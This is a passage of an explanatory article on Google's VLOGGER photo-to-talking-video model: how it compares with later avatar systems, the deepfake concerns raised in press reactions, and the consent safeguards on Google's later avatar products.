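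The study was small, with thirty videos and five raters, and CyberHost's developers ran it. But Google chose the demonstrations, and companies rarely put their worst results on a project page. The lip-sync gap is too large to dismiss because of the study's limits. VLOGGER's lip-sync distance of 11.13 is worse than any score in Google's own comparison, and the raters' judgments matched the software's measurements. One likely reason is that the mouth is tiny in VLOGGER's frames before they are enlarged.

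VLOGGER scores highest on hand-detection confidence, but Lin and colleagues attribute this to most of its videos having very little motion, and a hand at rest is easy to detect. Its hands moved about half as much as CyberHost's. This fits the concern that a loss on all movement, along with a diffusion model's tendency to dampen motion, would make gestures subdued.

Lin and colleagues trained CyberHost on 200 hours of video, an eleventh of VLOGGER's total, and concluded that its advantage comes from better design. The advantage can't come from a larger dataset, but it may not come from dropping the 3D body either, because CyberHost also works at a higher resolution, about 640 by 384, and builds on different pretrained models.

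### From two stages to one

Lin and colleagues make three arguments against two-stage systems in general: two networks are more complicated to train than one, a pose or mesh carries little of the subtle expression in a real face, and mistakes in the estimated poses pass into the finished video. The last argument applies directly to VLOGGER, which learned from estimated poses. The EMO team had already made the argument about expression in relation to face meshes.

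CyberHost works without a full plan of the motion, but it still uses several hints about anatomy: a skeleton detected in the photograph, a box that limits how far the torso may move, and a score for how sharp the hands should be. When the developers removed any one of these, the hands and the overall video got worse.

ByteDance built its next system, *OmniHuman-1*, from a model that already generated video from text, whereas VLOGGER started from one that generated still images. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that strict filtering had held the field back. Speech has little to do with camera movement or background motion, so developers who train only on speech discard footage in which these vary, as VLOGGER's filters did, and lose the human movement it contains.

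OmniHuman-1 keeps such footage and trains in three steps, first on text and images, then also on audio, and finally also on body poses. A clip with poor lip sync is still useful for the first step. Poses determine movement so closely that a model given both poses and audio tends to make little use of the audio. The developers therefore use poses in a smaller share of the training. Poses help train OmniHuman-1, but it doesn't need them to generate a video from only a photograph and speech, whereas every VLOGGER video depends on a body representation.

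OmniHuman-1's training set held 18,700 hours, of which 13%, or about 2,400 hours, met the standards for lip sync and visible poses. That is close to VLOGGER's 2,200 hours. The big difference was the other 16,000 or so hours, which VLOGGER's approach could not use. The OmniHuman-1 paper cites VLOGGER as an example of a system whose larger dataset had not brought the gains seen in language models, but leaves it out of the scored comparisons. Among the systems that were compared, OmniHuman-1 had the best lip-sync confidence on both portrait datasets, scoring 5.20 on one of them against SadTalker's 3.84.

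Other developers drew similar conclusions about VLOGGER's design. *OmniAvatar* (2025) describes research as converging on end-to-end generation, and criticises two-stage systems for limited expressiveness and drift over time. *Let Them Talk* (2025) extends single-model generation to conversations between several people. *EMO2* (January 2025) faults VLOGGER for "insufficient correlation with audio input", which agrees with the CyberHost ratings. Yet EMO2 also has two stages: it generates hand movements from the speech, then uses them to guide a video model that fills in the face and upper body. Its developers dropped the full 3D plan but kept the part for hands, where speech gives the least guidance and errors are easiest to see.

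By 2026 the single-model approach was dominant. *AptAvatar* (2026) lists Wan-S2V, InfiniteTalk and LongCat-Video-Avatar as video models that had extended speech-driven animation to long videos and the full body. VLOGGER could also produce long videos, but its results showed only the head and upper body. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.5 Technical Report* (May 2026) presents an openly released system with accurate lip sync, a stable full body and consistent identity in long videos. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (October 2026) describes two open models that take one photograph, speech and a text prompt. The larger has 21 billion parameters. In side-by-side human ratings, which the VLOGGER preprint lacked, the larger model on average matched or beat two commercial systems and the strongest open one, and raters preferred its lip sync.

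Speed has improved as well. CyberHost needed about 65 seconds on one high-end processor to generate each second of video. Kandinsky's developers trained a version of their larger model that needs only 16 denoising steps. It runs 5.4 times faster than the original and matched or beat it on nearly all their measures. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (November 2026) cites several recent systems designed to stream avatars in real time.

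Hands and body motion remain difficult. *Beyond Monologue* (2026) compares its system with several recent ones and finds distorted hands in EchoMimic, stiff bodies in OmniAvatar and a poor likeness in Hallo3. Developers have an incentive to pick examples that make competitors look bad, but OmniAvatar's developers also acknowledged that the field struggled to combine accurate lip sync with fluid full-body movement.

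The 3D body is still used, but in a different role. *AudioAvatar* (2026), presented at CVPR a year after VLOGGER, criticises video models because a person's appearance drifts in long sequences and because they must repeat the slow denoising process for every new video. Its developers build a 3D avatar of one particular person, which looks the same every time it is rendered. According to the paper's supplement, they train the avatar to move using talking videos generated by large video diffusion models, whereas VLOGGER used a 3D body to guide a video model. For a company that wants the same presenter every day, building the avatar once could make more sense than generating each video from scratch.

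## Kept in the laboratory: deepfake concerns, reactions and Google's later avatars

Google has not released VLOGGER, although several of the systems that overtook it are free to download. Corona and colleagues have published a preprint, a project page with demonstration videos and, in 2025, the conference paper. At the top of the project page, they link to a paper, a supplement, a dataset and a video, but not to code, model weights or an online demo.

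### What the team said about misuse

The preprint's main text doesn't discuss deepfakes. It closes with a note that supplementary material covers "limitations and societal impact". ZDNET looked for the supplement on the project page in March 2024 but didn't find it. It asked Corona about the supplement and had received no reply when its article came out. The page now has a link labelled "Supp", but none of the news articles discussed below reports what the team wrote there about misuse.

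The main text discusses one ethical question, fairness. Corona and colleagues hoped that releasing MENTOR would help other researchers address "critical fairness issues", such as systems that work worse on dark skin. Fairness matters to people who want an avatar, but it doesn't protect people who don't want one, since a system that animates every face equally well can also make equally good deepfakes of anyone.

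In the preprint, the team argued that people don't find chatbots natural enough to feel empathy with them, and that gaze, facial expressions and body movement would help. They had customer service, telemedicine and education in mind. The main text similarly doesn't mention that a realistic face that wins a patient's trust could win a fraud victim's trust in the same way.

The planned release of MENTOR was also limited to video IDs, face fits and estimated body poses, with no mention of the footage. The fits and poses describe how people moved, but the accompanying speech is in Google's internal videos, which another laboratory would also need to train a system like VLOGGER. The project page has a "Dataset" link, but it is unclear whether the team ever released the annotations.

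Corona's team gave no reason for withholding the model, either in the preprint or on the project page. Google's page for the conference paper includes the abstract but doesn't mention release. No known statement from Google supports the idea that it withheld the model for fear of deepfakes, which dominated the press coverage, and research groups leave models unreleased for many reasons unrelated to danger.

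Microsoft did give a reason for withholding a very similar system, VASA-1, which also animates a single portrait from speech, though only the head. Its researchers presented VASA-1 in April 2024, a month after VLOGGER, and said they had no plans to release a demo or a product until they were certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with regulation. The condition is vague, but outsiders can at least hold Microsoft to it, whereas Google set no condition for VLOGGER.

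The research continued after Microsoft's refusal. In *VASA-3D*, Xu, Chen and colleagues again started from one portrait, using videos from VASA-1 to train a 3D talking head that runs in real time and can be viewed from different angles. They note that every portrait in the paper shows a person who doesn't exist.

### Reactions in March 2024

The most common concern was how little source material VLOGGER needs. In *Dystopian Google AI Tool Turns Still Images into Creepy Talking Videos*, for the technology site Futurism, Maggie Harrison Dupré argued that the same features Google presented as advances made the model dangerous. Because VLOGGER requires no training for each person, it could presumably fake almost anyone from one picture, "including everyday people who aren't in the public eye". At the time, making a convincing video deepfake usually took several AI tools. Harrison Dupré thought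 VLOGGER would shorten the process, although the user would still have to supply the voice.

Harrison Dupré also complained that the researchers did not mention abuse. The paper's main text does not mention it, but does refer to a supplement on societal impact, which Harrison Dupré did not note.

BGR's *Google Researchers Have A Scary New Way To Make AI-Generated Videos* (2024) raised the same worry. It asked what would stop someone from using a photograph of any random person, and answered that VLOGGER "will let you do just that". A social-media post embedded in the article said that now "anybody can become a YouTuber". Both described the model as if the public could use it, but nobody outside Google could.

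ZDNET was more worried about politics, and gave the example of a fake in which a political figure says something catastrophic about imminent nuclear war. It also stressed that a user could manipulate the people in VLOGGER's videos "like puppets", whereas OpenAI's video generator Sora simply produces a scene.

The nuclear example is vivid, but Harrison Dupré's objection is the stronger argument against VLOGGER in particular, because VLOGGER's contribution was to remove the need for footage. Hours of footage exist of any head of state, so a forger could already take a real speech and change the lips with a tool such as Wav2Lip. Many people would also check a clip like that. A private person may have dozens of photographs online but no video, and hardly anyone would check a fake of them.

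BGR found some reassurance in the mouth movements, which in some examples looked unnatural enough to give the video away. It concluded that VLOGGER wasn't yet good enough to be much use for deepfakes or misinformation campaigns. Harrison Dupré also found the movement robotic, and VentureBeat judged that the people in the videos could still be distinguished from real ones. The low lip-sync ratings in the later CyberHost comparison suggest that they were right about the quality.

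A poor-quality fake may still do harm. BGR remarked that this kind of AI "doesn't have to be perfect to be useful". A worried relative watching a short clip on a phone is much easier to fool than a professional rater. BGR also expected Google to keep improving VLOGGER by giving it more material, but most of the visible progress came from other systems.

Some writers focused on VLOGGER's possible uses. In *I'm cautiously excited by Google's VLOGGER AI*, Natalie Fear wrote that she felt "existential dread" at first but became more positive because the model could improve dubbed video and stand in for people in online meetings. Tom's Guide's *Google's new VLOGGER AI lets you create a lifelike avatar* described possible video calls that would transmit only sound and animate a still picture at the other end, using far less bandwidth. VentureBeat suggested that actors could license detailed 3D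 models of themselves for new performances.

Tom's Guide also pointed out that companies such as HeyGen and Synthesia already sold similar tools, which tempers both the excitement and the alarm about VLOGGER. But the site described Synthesia's customers as going to the company's offices to have an avatar made. Having to appear in person makes it hard for someone to be turned into an avatar without their knowledge, whereas VLOGGER works from a photograph, which anyone can copy.

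Readers of Slashdot, a technology forum, argued about whether the technology had honest uses. One could think of no good reason to want a false animation of a real person, and called the technology "more aligned to the abusers than the honest or creative users". Another suggested having a great-grandfather read out a letter the family had kept, or recreating a lecture by Socrates, as long as the video was labelled as a recreation. The label is very important in these examples because the people shown are dead and can't consent.

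All of these reactions were to what VLOGGER could do, and there was very little reaction to Google not releasing it. Tom's Guide mentioned that the model "isn't currently available to try" and called it a research project with some fun demo videos. Fear said it was in an early research phase. None of the writers praised Google for restraint or complained about the lack of access.

### Google's avatars for the public

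Google began offering talking avatars to customers in 2025 through Google Vids, the video editor in its Workspace office suite. The first ones were ready-made presenters that read out the user's script. That December, Google (2025) switched them to its video-generation model Veo 3.1 and recommended them for staff training and internal announcements. The company also reported that people preferred its avatars five times as often as those on other platforms, but did not describe the test.

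A ready-made presenter carries little risk of impersonation, because the user doesn't choose whose face it has. Google then loosened its limits on avatars in stages. In April 2026, users could refine custom avatars by asking for changes such as glasses, a hat or a new location, and pair them with one of seven voices (Google, 2026). Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google now lets you try its custom AI avatars without signing up* that the company opened avatars in Vids to all account holders in the United States for free in June.

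Google introduced avatars of real users in May 2026 with Gemini Omni, a model that makes video from any mix of text, images, audio and video. *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented the avatar feature as a way to make videos that look and sound like the user. Google launched the model in the Gemini app, the video tool Flow and YouTube Shorts.

To make an avatar in Gemini on a computer, the user scans a QR code with a phone and then records their face and voice. In *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, Google tells account owners to record themselves, with no other people or pictures of faces in the background. Users must be at least 18, and the feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

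The recording is probably the most useful of these safeguards against the danger Harrison Dupré described, because someone who has only a stranger's photograph can't easily record that stranger's face and voice. The recording is weaker as proof of identity. It shows that somebody was in front of the phone, but Google's instructions don't explain how the company confirms that this person owns the account.

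When Google launched Omni, it held back one function, the editing of speech and other audio in existing videos, saying it was still testing how to offer this responsibly. VLOGGER could partly do this two years earlier, as its dubbing demonstrations showed. However, Google's statement was about Omni and is not evidence of what the company was thinking in 2024.

In July, Google added "personal avatars" of real users to Vids. A user uploads a selfie and a short voice recording, then types what the avatar should say (Luk, 2026, *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates*). Google limited the feature to adults in certain regions who had a paid AI plan or a business account. It also tied each avatar to the user's account and allowed only the account holder's likeness. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*, described this rule as a way to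 prevent misuse.

Every generated clip also carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies it as made with AI. People can check Omni videos for the watermark in the Gemini app, Chrome or Google Search. In 2024, ZDNET had hoped for neural networks that would tell real speakers from fake ones. SynthID does only part of that job, because it helps only when the clip came from a tool that adds the watermark and the viewer is suspicious enough to check.

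Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social* that by the end of October users could also lend their avatars to each other. The owner enters a friend's Gmail address, and the friend accepts or declines. A friend who accepts can then write prompts such as "Show me and @Dave doing a silly dance".

The owner can set an expiry date or withdraw access, but images and videos the friend has already made remain. The published procedure also has no step for Dave to approve individual videos. He consents once to the friend's access, then depends on the friend's judgment and Google's general rules.

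### From one photograph again

On 2 November 2026, Google announced a feature much closer to VLOGGER. According to HelenTech's Japanese report, *Google Vids、アップロードした画像からカスタムアバターを作成可能に* (2026), Vids users can now turn a single image from their computer, Google Drive or Google Photos into a custom avatar. Google recommends a bright, wide picture with a clearly visible face and a plain background. Users can then tidy the background and correct the lighting in Vids.

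Mehta (2026), in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*, presented this as a shortcut because it skips the face scan and voice recording. The user has to choose an existing voice instead. Mehta also saw an advantage in making several avatars with different looks from different photographs.

| Type of avatar | What the user provides | Voice | Reported rule on whose face |
|---|---|---|---|
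| Gemini avatar, May 2026 | Recording of face and voice | User's own | Account owner must make the recording |
| Personal avatar in Vids, July 2026 | Selfie and voice recording | User's own | Account holder only |
| Custom avatar from a photo in Vids, November 2026 | One uploaded image | Ready-made | None reported |

Google stated the account-holder rule for personal avatars, which are a separate feature from custom avatars. Neither HelenTech nor Mehta mentions an age limit for custom avatars or a check that an uploaded photograph shows the person uploading it, though Google may well screen uploads in ways they don't report. The watermark probably does apply to custom avatars, since Luk promised in the announcement that every generated clip would include SynthID.

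The ready-made voice is a real restriction, because VLOGGER accepts any recording, including an imitation of the person in the photograph. But it protects famous people better than private ones, since most viewers know roughly how their president sounds and would notice a stock voice, but wouldn't notice one used for a stranger. If Google does no further checking, the March 2024 concern about photographs of ordinary people applies more to this feature than to any of Google's earlier avatars.

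The release did not go smoothly. HelenTech reported that Google began a gradual rollout on 30 October to organisations that take new features early, and planned to extend it to others from 20 November. Eligible users included people with personal accounts. HelenTech had the feature working in its own Workspace account by 3 November.

McNeal (2026), in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost*, reported that Google delayed the rollout of custom avatars to personal accounts a day after announcing it. The company gave no explanation or new date. McNeal mentions no delay for business customers. The reason may have been concern about impersonation, a technical fault, or something else.

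On 17 November, Google made personal avatars free for people with personal accounts. The free feature is the one with safeguards. Users scan a QR code to create the likeness, and Google allows only the account holder's own. McNeal treats this release as the end of the delay, although the feature announced on 2 November needed only a photograph.

In its summary of the free release, Google (2026) invites people to "create custom avatars", but then describes a selfie and a voice recording, which is the procedure for a personal avatar. McNeal also lists designing a custom avatar among the things personal-account users can now do, but does not say whether they can start from an uploaded photograph. Google may have resumed both features, or it may have given personal accounts only the more carefully controlled one.

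None of this proves that the products descend from VLOGGER. Google credits Veo 3.1 for the avatars in Vids and Gemini Omni for the videos that users make with Gemini avatars, and its announcements don't mention VLOGGER. The later models could use some of VLOGGER's ideas or data, but a similar function is weak evidence of that, especially since other companies had built speech-driven avatars without VLOGGER's 3D body.
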